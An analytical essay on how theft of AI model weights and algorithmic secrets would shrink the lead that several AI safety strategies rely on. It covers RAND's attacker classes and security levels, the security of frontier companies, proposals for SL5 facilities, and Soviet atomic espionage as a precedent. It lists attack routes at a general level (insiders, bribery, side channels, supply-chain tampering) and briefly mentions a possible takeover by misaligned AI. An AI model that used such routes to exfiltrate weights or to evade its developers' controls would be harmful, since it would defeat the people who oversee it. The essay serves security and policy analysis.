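# Model weight theft as a failure point for AI strategies that depend on a lead

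## Plans that depend on staying ahead, and what theft does to them

The most capable artificial intelligence models come from a few American companies. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that Chinese models have tended to trail by about half a year, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports an estimate of six to nine months from former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Several published plans for the arrival of very powerful AI are lead-dependent, meaning they work only if a particular company, country or coalition stays ahead for some period. In each, a responsible company or a group of democracies has to be ahead when the technology becomes dangerous, and has to use that lead before it runs out.

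Theft is a problem for all of these plans. A trained model is a computer file that can be copied, and some of the know-how behind it could be explained in a short conversation. A state that obtains either closes part of the gap without doing the work itself.

### What plans use a lead for

A lead is how far one developer is ahead of a rival, measured in months of the leader's own progress. If the rival's best model in December matches the leader's best model from June, the lead is six months. The rival may need more or less than six months to match the leader's December model.

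A lead matters to safety researchers mainly because it gives them time. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of the essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024, anticipates an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors very quickly. In the middle of it, the leader might have to stop for six months or move much of its computing power to alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Only a developer with months to spare can do that. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a draft plan for a company that is 1 to 12 months ahead. The company keeps going until its models could automate both AI research and safety work, then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. It saves a little of the lead because the AI systems that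 take over the work will also need time to proceed carefully. The plan's originators think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result even if the company follows the plan.

How much safety work is possible depends heavily on how much time is available. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) sorts plans by this time, which is about ten years if governments cooperate closely, one to three years if the US government secures the time, and two to nine months if a leading company has only its own lead to rely on.

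A lead can also give a country bargaining power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, predicts that a large American lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade, and argues that this would be the best position from which to hold AI safety talks with China. Situational Awareness goes further and rejects a treaty between equals, arguing that either side could break it and race to a decisive advantage. It concludes that the United States has to lead and then enforce safety norms on everyone else.

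Another aim is denial, which means keeping a dangerous ability out of other hands. In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios, American companies release much stronger models in 2028 and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Situational Awareness also describes the danger from smaller states, and gives the example of a North Korean bioweapons programme that no longer depends on the skill of a few scientists.

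A leader cannot use the same months for all of these purposes. If it pauses development for half a year to do safety work, it enters negotiations with a smaller advantage, and its rivals reach the dangerous ability sooner.

### Democratic leads, and leads meant for sharing

A democratic-lead plan requires democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, which in practice means keeping the United States and its allies ahead of China. Situational Awareness argues that a dictator with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, could rule permanently, since a robotic army and police force would never rebel. Anthropic makes a related argument about surveillance, which until now has needed many willing people. It also argues that when two countries are nearly level, companies release models with fewer checks and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic's target is a lead of 12 to 24 months,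 which it thinks is within reach if the United States tightens its controls on chip exports and stops Chinese developers from copying American models through their outputs. That lead would be two to four times the half-year gap in Lohn's testimony.

In a lead-then-share plan, the leader gets ahead and then offers others safety methods, access or benefits. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes a proposal of this sort from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which a coalition of democracies spreads the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". *Situational Awareness* cites a nuclear precedent, in which countries received help with peaceful uses of the technology in return for joining a nonproliferation regime. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* includes a version for companies,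 in which the leader solves alignment and passes the solution to its competitors. This works only if the solution takes few resources to adopt, because a competitor in a hurry will not adopt it otherwise.

Theft damages the two kinds of offer differently. A government that already has the model has less reason to offer anything in exchange for access to it. The leader can still give safety methods to anyone, including the thief, and may be even keener to do so, but it has less time to find them.

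### What a rival can take

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND, an American research institute, says they encode the model's core capabilities. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, with or without its safeguards.

Algorithmic insights, or algorithmic secrets, are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They are much smaller than weights. *Security Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, puts a month's most important insights at 1 kilobyte and the weights at about 2 terabytes. (Dean calls this a difference of about a million times, but the figures differ by a factor of two billion.) Dean estimates that around a thousand employees at a leading company have fairly broad access to the insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. A company can watch for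 terabytes leaving a data centre but has little hope of noticing a kilobyte that an employee remembers, which limits how large a lead based on insights alone can get.

Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, shows how much algorithmic insights are worth. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays, gives his growth rates as half an order of magnitude a year for both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, or slightly more than threefold each and tenfold together. If a hypothetical leader has ten times its rival's chips and algorithms ten times as efficient, its effective compute is a hundred times the rival's. If the rival then learns all of the algorithms, the ratio drops to ten, the part that comes from chips. In *Lock down the labs*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimated that the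 secrets American companies would build up before human-level AI would be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power, while export controls would perhaps triple Chinese companies' costs. These are forecasts from 2024, but if they are anywhere near right, a government that controls chips and ignores leaks protects the less valuable of its two advantages.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which transfers abilities without transferring the weights. In written testimony to a House committee on China, Kyle Chan described it as a way for Chinese companies to improve their models despite a shortage of computing power. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds that once one Chinese developer has acquired an American model's abilities, other Chinese developers can distil from that developer's model (CNAS, 2026).

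When a rival steals the weights, the leader immediately loses the advantage it had built up. The weights contain the result of all the leader's data, experiments and training runs, and the thief can use them without understanding any of that work. Leaked insights help a rival only after it applies them in its own training runs, so the gap does not change on the day of the leak. After that, the rival progresses faster, and the leader's lead grows more slowly or stops growing. Distillation is closer to a leak in this respect, since every new release that the rival can query speeds it up a little.

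The distinction is imperfect. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner concedes that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would have done little for China without the recipe, because a stolen model becomes outdated and the thief cannot build the next one. He fears the theft of a model that can do AI research, which would give the thief the leader's past progress and also speed up the thief's own progress from then on.

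### The arithmetic of one theft

In an illustrative case, the leader is 12 months ahead and the rival moves at half the leader's speed, making half a month of progress each calendar month. If the leader stops, the rival catches up after 12 ÷ 0.5 = 24 months, so that is the longest the leader can stop without falling behind.

Now the rival steals a model that is two months behind the leader's best. The rival needs a month to get it running, during which the leader advances another month, so the lead is now 3 months. The leader can stop for 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 months before the rival catches up. If the leader continues at full speed instead, it gains half a month on the rival every month, so regaining the nine months of lead it lost takes 9 ÷ 0.5 = 18 months, provided there isn't another theft.

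So far, the theft has moved the rival forward without making it faster. Suppose the rival also uses the stolen model for its own research, and its speed rises to 0.75 times the leader's. The time the leader can stop before the rival catches up falls to 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4 months. When the leader is working, its lead now grows by only a quarter of a month per month, so recovery takes 9 ÷ 0.25 = 36 months.

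| Situation | Lead (months) | Rival's speed | Affordable stop (months) | Time to regain 12-month lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 12 | 0.5 | 24 | – |
| After it, same speed | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 18 |
| After it, stolen model speeds up research | 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 36 |
| After it, chip shortage slows the rival | 3 | 0.25 | 12 | 12 |

The remaining lead of 3 months depends on the age of the stolen model and the time the rival needs to run it, not on the size of the original lead. A leader that was 24 months ahead, the top of Anthropic's range, would also drop to 3. A larger lead therefore doesn't protect against this kind of loss and means the leader loses more.

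If such a theft happens every year and the rival advances at half the leader's speed, the lead grows from 3 months to 9 between thefts, then falls back to 3, and never returns to 12. Situational Awareness contrasts a lead of one to two years, which leaves a reasonable margin for safety, with a lead of one to two months, which leaves none. The 3-month lead that remains after each theft is much closer to the second case.

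Leaked insights have a different effect in the same calculation. Suppose the lead is still 12 months, but leaks raise the rival's speed from 0.5 to 0.75 of the leader's. The lead doesn't change immediately, but the longest the leader can pause before the rival catches up falls from 24 months to 16. If the leader doesn't pause, after a year it is 15 months ahead instead of 18. It may well not notice the loss, because its lead is still growing.

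Assuming that the rival moves at half the leader's speed probably overstates the leader's advantage. Lohn describes Chinese models as staying about half a year behind, which means they are improving at roughly the leader's speed. At equal speeds, a leader with a six-month lead can stop for six months before the rival catches up, and it cannot regain lost ground just by continuing at the same speed.

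A leader that slows down may also slow its rival. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a scenario in which China's progress comes mostly from leaked models and algorithms. If the American companies slow down, there is less to leak, so China slows down too, and an early slowdown loses little of the lead. In the example, if half of the rival's speed came from fresh leaks, a leader that stopped would have 12 ÷ 0.25 = 48 months instead of 24. This effect ends once the rival has a model that can do research by itself, because it no longer needs the leader's discoveries.

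### A thief short of chips

The main objection is that a stolen model is not much use without computing power. A thief with few chips can run fewer copies of it and will train the next model more slowly. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of computing capacity at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic also argues that the advantage compounds, because having more chips allows more of the experiments needed to find better algorithms.

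In this arithmetic, a chip shortage mostly affects the rival's speed, though it might also lengthen the month the rival needs to get the model running. If the shortage holds the rival to a quarter of the leader's speed even with the stolen model's help, the leader can stop for 3 ÷ 0.25 = 12 months before the rival catches up. If it keeps working instead, it regains its old lead in 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12 months. Both results are far better for the leader than the earlier 4 and 36 months. Without the theft, though, the leader could have stopped for 48 months against a rival this slow. At any given rival speed, the theft shortens the possible stop by three-quarters. For the leader to keep the 24 months it started with, the rival's speed would have to fall to an eighth of the leader's.

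The record so far suggests that chips alone could not do that. Chinese developers have had roughly a sixth of the American capacity and have stayed about half a year behind, so their speed has not fallen in proportion to their chips. Anthropic says this is because they have smuggled chips, rented others in foreign data centres and distilled American models, and that they would slow down if Washington closed those routes. That may be right, but nobody has tried it yet. Distillation weakens the objection because, as CNAS notes, the copier generates its training data on American machines and saves its own chips for other work. The national totals may also exaggerate the gap, since American capacity is split between competing companies and much of it serves customers. Dean forecast that China would merge its companies' efforts into one national project, and a pooled 12 percent might not be so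 small compared with what any single American company can spare for research.

Situational Awareness gives two more reasons to doubt that the United States would stay ahead anyway. China builds power plants much faster, so it may close the chip gap. A Chinese project might also skip precautions that slow an American one, and then equal models would be enough for it to win.

The most useful response, *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, accepts most of the objection. It predicts that China will steal the important early models if powerful AI comes soon. The remaining gap would then depend on how much computing power each side has, how long China takes to adapt to the stolen models, and how well each side uses what it has. Computing power matters most, because the AI systems can themselves help with the other two. Export controls therefore have to cover the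 chips that run models as well as those that train them. On this view theft still does harm, but the objection is a reason to protect the advantage in chips, since that is what remains of the lead after a theft.

A shortage of chips also does little to help with denial. A thief with few chips can run only a few copies of a model, but each copy is as capable as the original. In April 2026 Lohn gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and was not then open to the public. Lohn pointed out that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do, and that the company's backlog of thousands of unpatched flaws made theft even more tempting. A few copies aimed at a few important systems could do a lot of harm with very little hardware.

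### What guarding a lead costs

Protecting weights from theft also reduces a developer's lead, because it slows the developer's own research. *Implications of the AI security gap*, by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that people in AI badly underestimate how large this slowdown would be under strict security. Researchers would wait for approval before running experiments, see fewer results from other teams, and often have to do without the newest models. Safety research might suffer most, because much of it involves testing how the most capable model available responds.

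Situational Awareness argues that a country which keeps 90 percent of its speed and all of its secrets is better off than one which keeps its full speed and loses everything. In the example, the leader lost nine months of progress to the theft. A 10 percent slowdown would lose it 1.2 months a year, so the slowdown is worth accepting if it prevents one theft in seven and a half years. This argument depends on the slowdown being only about 10 percent. Security at the top of RAND's five-level scale, against the best efforts of the most capable states, could slow the leader far more, and at half speed it would no longer gain anything on the rival in the example. Each company also bears the whole burden of its own security while domestic competitors overtake it and the benefit goes to the country.

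A stranger objection is that better security might make countries race harder, because winning is worth less if the loser can steal the winner's model. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* raises this only as a possibility. It would matter much only if somebody were holding back now because their weights are easy to steal, but Lohn describes American companies as racing for the most capable systems regardless of cost.

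Another approach is to make states less willing to attempt theft. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first in importance. In the example, deterrence would work by making thefts less frequent, and a leader that went 18 months without one would regain its lead.

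A company's lead is temporary even if no state can steal from it. *Implications of the AI security gap* considers such a company and predicts that other Western groups, and perhaps Chinese ones, would still build human-level AI within about a year of the company doing so. Either it is safe for all of them to have it, or something has to stop them during that year, which the post argues would probably require strong intervention by the US government.

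## The security such plans assume and the security companies have

A leader that wants to spend a year on safety work has to keep rivals from stealing its best model during that year. How much protection this takes depends on who is trying to steal it. The usual measure comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes and protection into five levels. Keeping a model from China requires at least level 4, and level 5 once the Chinese government makes stealing it a top priority. The most recent assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at about level 3.

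### How RAND built its scale

Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, and six were government information security specialists. The rest came from the security industry, specialized in insider threats, or had previously worked at frontier companies. The authors also looked for evidence of past use of each attack method. Where they found none, they kept the method only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several vouched for cases that never became public.

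"Securing AI Model Weights" identifies 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories, with 15 vectors, cover ordinary hacking, which includes running unauthorized code, using compromised passwords, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a less secure copy of the weights. Five more vectors are specific to AI, including distillation. The remaining 18 go beyond ordinary hacking and include reaching isolated networks, picking up signals that hardware gives off, entering buildings, tampering with suppliers' products, and bribing, blackmailing or planting employees. A company has to defend against all nine categories, because even perfect software security would not prevent a bribed engineer from stealing the weights.

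The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company. By these estimates, eight vectors were feasible only for states, so a company that has worried only about criminals may have no defence against these eight. The estimates were close for ordinary hacking and for weak attackers, but varied widely for what states can do. RAND also warns that the scores may be too low, since most state operations never become public and so are missing from an analysis of known attacks.

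### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

RAND calls an attacker's strength its operational capacity (OC), and defines each security level (SL) by the class of attacker it should stop.

| Attacker class | Typical attackers | Matching level | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 | Commercial security products, basic access control |
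| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | SL2 | Industry best practice everywhere, weights on servers only |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Few people with access, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of defence |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | SL4 | Critical protections built into hardware, four layers |
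| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | SL5 | Complete network isolation, eight layers |

The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. By comparison, RAND cites an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea's entire spending on cyber operations. A model that could decide a race between two countries would be an obvious target for an OC5 operation, so plans that depend on a lead need the highest level of security when the lead matters most.

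At SL3, a company keeps its weights on dedicated machines under central control. Employees work with the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team, with access to the company's designs and code, regularly tries to break in. The company can't rely on any single barrier because the attacker may already be an employee or may have taken over an employee's computer.

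At SL4, the company stops trusting software at critical points, because a state may know of flaws that nobody else has found. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The company also periodically tests its employees' integrity, vets its investors and prioritizes preventing leaks over its other goals. That would be a large change for a company racing its competitors to the next release.

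At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, except for copies that serve customers. Nobody enters the site unsupervised, and hardware and software come only from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. If a critical system fails, engineers may not plug in an outside device to fix it, even if customers have to wait. Overall, the protection must match what the US government requires for Top Secret intelligence.

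RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. It had excluded measures that depended on new research or might prove infeasible. RAND thought the obstacle was that nobody had yet developed much of the equipment, and that companies lacked some of the government's expertise and powers.

### Where the companies stand

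On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with security reviews of the companies (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). It also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and objected that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems.

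Anthropic's description of its own security weakens the objection. In a risk report in August, the company treated sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer could defend against such attackers, though it was investing heavily to be able to do so.

Other estimates are roughly similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, judges frontier companies to be "broadly equivalent" to SL3 and finds traces of SL4 in Anthropic's published documents. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on certain systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits how much data can leave, but it does this in the network, while SL4 requires doing it in hardware. In *Security*, a conference talk from May 2025, Thiergart put most frontier companies between SL2 and SL3 and some much lower,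 a personal estimate based on dealing with the companies. If it was right, the leading companies have gained less than one level in a year and a half, and the remaining levels are harder to reach.

Public commitments have been no more ambitious. In the 2025 policy proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for comparable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminals and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

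### Why outsiders can hardly check

A security level means that a certain kind of attacker would probably fail to steal the model. Nobody can observe this directly. RAND's lists of measures are estimates of the minimum needed for each level, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still have its model stolen through one unprotected copy.

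Evidence that would help an outsider judge a company's security includes its network design, the list of people with access and the results of attempted break-ins. The same information would help a thief, so companies have a good reason to keep it secret, as well as a convenient excuse. The absence of known thefts is also weak evidence of good security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but a successful theft by a state would probably not become public for years.

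A convincing test of SL4 or SL5 would need attackers as good as a state's. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, since commercial testers can't reproduce some of what states do. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among possible improvements. Three of that paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits to AI companies, and the paper discloses that the firm could profit from the recommendation. Such conflicts of interest are common because the people best placed to judge the companies' security often work for them or sell to them.

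### Models that nobody outside can use

Companies usually have better models than the ones they sell, because they test new models for some time before release and keep others for internal use only. In the earlier example, a leader 12 months ahead lost a model two months behind its best, which left it a lead of three months. If the thief instead steals a model on public sale that is six months behind the leader's newest internal one, and takes a month to get it running, the leader is then seven months ahead. It can stop for 14 months before a rival at half its speed catches up. If the thief steals the newest internal model, the leader is one month ahead and can stop for two months.

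Rivals can distil a model that is on sale without stealing it, but they have no such access to an internal model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that Chinese developers could distil a stolen internal model into smaller, cheaper ones, which would let them get more use out of scarce chips. It also raises the possibility that Chinese hackers know more about the most advanced American models than American officials do.

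Some internal models are dangerous for other reasons. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists versions without safeguards, which companies use for safety testing, and models that researchers have trained to misbehave in order to study them. Others have access to the systems the company uses to train its next models. A company may never evaluate some of these models, because it doesn't intend to release them.

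Internal models should become more valuable as AI takes over more AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect a frontier model at that stage to earn its developer more through internal research than through sales. A developer would then have less reason to release its best model, and a rival would have more reason to steal it.

Internal models have no customers, which gives the defender one advantage. RAND assumed that a typical model has to be available online, and this limits how far a company can isolate it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore proposes starting with the riskiest internal models and protecting them against OC4 attackers or stronger, while the rest of the company continues as before. This would be cheaper than moving everything to a higher level at once, but it would still heavily burden the research staff, who are the main users of those models.

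### Making SL5 available

Nevo argued in 2025 that the United States was still years from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, even if national security suddenly depended on it. Nevo proposed a national sprint of two to three years, led from the White House and covering hardware, software, personnel, facilities and security operations. The aim is "optionality", meaning that the tools, buildings and procedures for SL5 would exist before anyone had to use them. Companies could keep working at their present speed until they or the government decided that a model needed the protection.

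Competition discourages companies from paying for this security, so Nevo doesn't expect the market to provide it. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) likewise want the U.S. government to treat the companies' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started in March 2025, had about 100 people working on technical questions by 2026, including security engineers from frontier companies and government specialists. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, dated March 2026 and published in May, concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Anthropic's deputy head of security and OpenAI's head of security contributed, but that doesn't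 commit either company to adopting the standard.

The draft puts all sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in more isolated "weight enclaves". Each enclave is inside a single building and may run only tested and cryptographically signed programs. The rooms are shielded against stray radio signals and have no windows where safety codes permit. Two authorized people must be present whenever anyone is inside.

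A physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to hold even if the other defences fail. Copying out about 2 terabytes of weights, the size Dean assumed, would take 23 days at 1 megabyte a second and more than six years at 10 kilobytes a second. Compressing the file would shorten both times, but defenders would still have a long time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure more than about most others. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

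### Protecting the weights in hardware

Software has to read the weights to run a model, so encrypting them in storage isn't enough. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted everywhere except inside the chip that does the calculation, which prevents an attacker who takes over the surrounding computer from reading them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

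Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on the host computer's main processor, and chip vendors don't design against attackers with physical access to the chip. A cleverer attacker might also leak the weights by combining several operations that are each permitted. New security features take years to reach a chip, so a company that wants them by 2028 has to persuade its supplier while the design can still change.

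A more ambitious proposal is a tamper-resistant module built specifically for weights. It would resemble the devices banks use to store cryptographic keys, which carry out operations with a key without ever releasing it. The leaders Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and the secure weight module eighth.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic than its 2024 report. It describes an SL5 data centre that companies or governments could build today with proven technology, using devices that let data travel in only one direction. But the design is for running finished models, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. A government could keep a finished model safe in such a building, but a developer trying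 to stay ahead has to train new models and change its software constantly, and SL5 cannot yet be achieved for that work.

### What it would cost

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and suggests that the government own them and operate them in partnership with companies, as it does with the national laboratories. Pilot facilities would come first, and would run models but not train them.

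It is harder to estimate how much the draft standard would slow research. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because every program would first have to be tested and signed. Large amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on physical storage devices, which might rule out training one model across several sites. To limit the slowdown, the draft allows faster experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, including experiments that AI systems design and run.

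Thiergart warned in 2025 that the extreme separation of knowledge used in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Government clearances also take too long for these companies. Many of their key engineers aren't American citizens, and the engineers don't want to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft standard replaces government clearances with five tiers of private vetting, but leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough against a state. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen, while others thought this limit neither necessary nor feasible.

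In the earlier example, a 10 percent slowdown was worth accepting if it prevented one theft every seven and a half years. By the same rough calculation, if SL5 halves the speed of research, a developer loses six months of progress a year, and SL5 has to prevent two thefts every three years to be worth accepting. That is possible only if theft was likely to begin with. The calculation counts only lost lead, so a government worried about what a thief might do with the model would accept a larger slowdown.

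Timing may be a more serious problem than money. If Chinese developers are about half a year behind, the six months the Task Force allows for switching on SL5 are as long as the whole American lead. A company that waits until its model is obviously worth stealing will be vulnerable to theft during those months. Thiergart and colleagues also cite OpenAI's forecast of automated AI researchers by 2028. If that forecast is right, the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 leaves no margin.

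### Whether SL5 would be enough

Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation. There is good evidence for this view. SL5 requires protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence, and RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The draft standard says that nobody can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data, and that even the encrypted links between its sites may not withstand an attack by a state. The record of breaches also makes it hard to accept the opposite view, held by a few experts, that the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone.

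The reply is that security can help a great deal without being perfect. RAND's definition of SL5 requires only that a system could plausibly be said to stop most top-priority operations. Thiergart hopes to make attacks much more expensive, and Nevo's sprint aims first to stop the great majority of attackers, with the option of going further.

If a state mounts ten operations against a company in a year, and the company has a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. With a 99 percent chance of stopping each, that falls to about 10 percent. This assumes that the operations are independent, which is too simple, since the attacker would probe the same defences each time and learn from its failures.

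Better security also limits the number of attempts. A state can mount many OC4 operations but only a few OC5 operations, and it has to use one of those few if nothing less could succeed. An OC5 operation may take years, while the plans need to protect a lead for months or a couple of years, so delaying a theft could be nearly as good as preventing it. But a state can start early. If it already has people or hidden access inside a company, much of the delay has passed before the company builds its first enclave.

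The reply is also much stronger for weights than for know-how. With a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, stealing a model would take years, but stealing a month's most important insights would take a tenth of a second. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting such insights.

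## Soviet atomic espionage and the American lead, 1941 to 1949

The Soviet Union's theft of atomic secrets is the one completed case in which stolen know-how shortened a lead in a strategic technology. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union, with help from spies inside the American and British projects, tested a near copy on 29 August 1949. The American lead on that day, measured in the same way as an AI company's lead, was 49 months. By most estimates, it would have been one to three years longer without the spies. The lead lasted as long as it did largely because the Soviet Union was short of uranium and had to build an industry to process it, and spies could not supply the uranium or the industry.

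### What Moscow received, and when

The first important secret came from Britain's MAUD report, in which a committee of physicists concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and would need about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. Such uranium contains far more of the rare isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent with access to secret government files, sent the findings to Moscow that autumn, at about the time American scientists received them. The historian David Holloway says nobody in Moscow acted on them (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence and the police, suspected a trap because the information from his British agents seemed too good.

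Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. Kurchatov read the MAUD report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) dates the next big gain to March 1943, when Kurchatov learned, possibly from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium. This man-made element could also fuel a bomb, and chemists can separate it from uranium fairly easily, whereas enriching uranium took about 60 percent of the American project's budget.

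Fuchs was a German-born communist who came to the United States with the British scientists. Until August 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, which became the main American method of enriching uranium. He then moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. There he warned the Soviets that some plutonium atoms split on their own, which would set off a simple bomb too early. Holloway says this was completely new to the Soviets, since they had no plutonium to test.

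The American solution was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides at once. According to Ord, Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the implosion bomb in October 1944. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on sketches of the moulds for the explosives. *The Soviet Program Takes Root* says that Beria received a detailed plan of the bomb in October 1945, three months after the first test. By one Soviet estimate, the spies sent about 10,000 typewritten pages in all.

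Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, decided to copy the American plutonium bomb. Khariton later told Holloway they were under pressure to finish quickly. Copying a proven design also made a failed test less likely, and the scientists believed their fate depended on the result.

### Spies with permission to be there

The security staff at Los Alamos listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but as Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015), they caught no spies there. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all had legitimate jobs at the laboratory. The British government had vouched for Fuchs, and the Americans accepted this without investigating him themselves, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a congressional staff study.

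The project's managers thought their security was working. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a 1944 internal history, which held that prompt action had kept spies from passing on substantial information. A memo by the American codebreaking agency AFSA (1950) dates Fuchs's identification to August 1949, the month of the Soviet test. The public learned about Hall in 1995, when the government declassified the decoded Soviet cables. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reported on another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer. The congressional study of 1951 therefore left out two of the four spies now known to have worked at the laboratory.

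### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

American officials expected their monopoly to end, but much later than it did. The forecasts in this table come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and ORE was the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
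|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | 1952 to 1955 |
| November 1945 | Groves, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965 |
| 1946 | Physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | About 1951 |
| October 1946 | ORE | 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | ORE | Almost certainly not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |
| July 1948 | ORE | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
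| 24 August 1949 | ORE | Unchanged |

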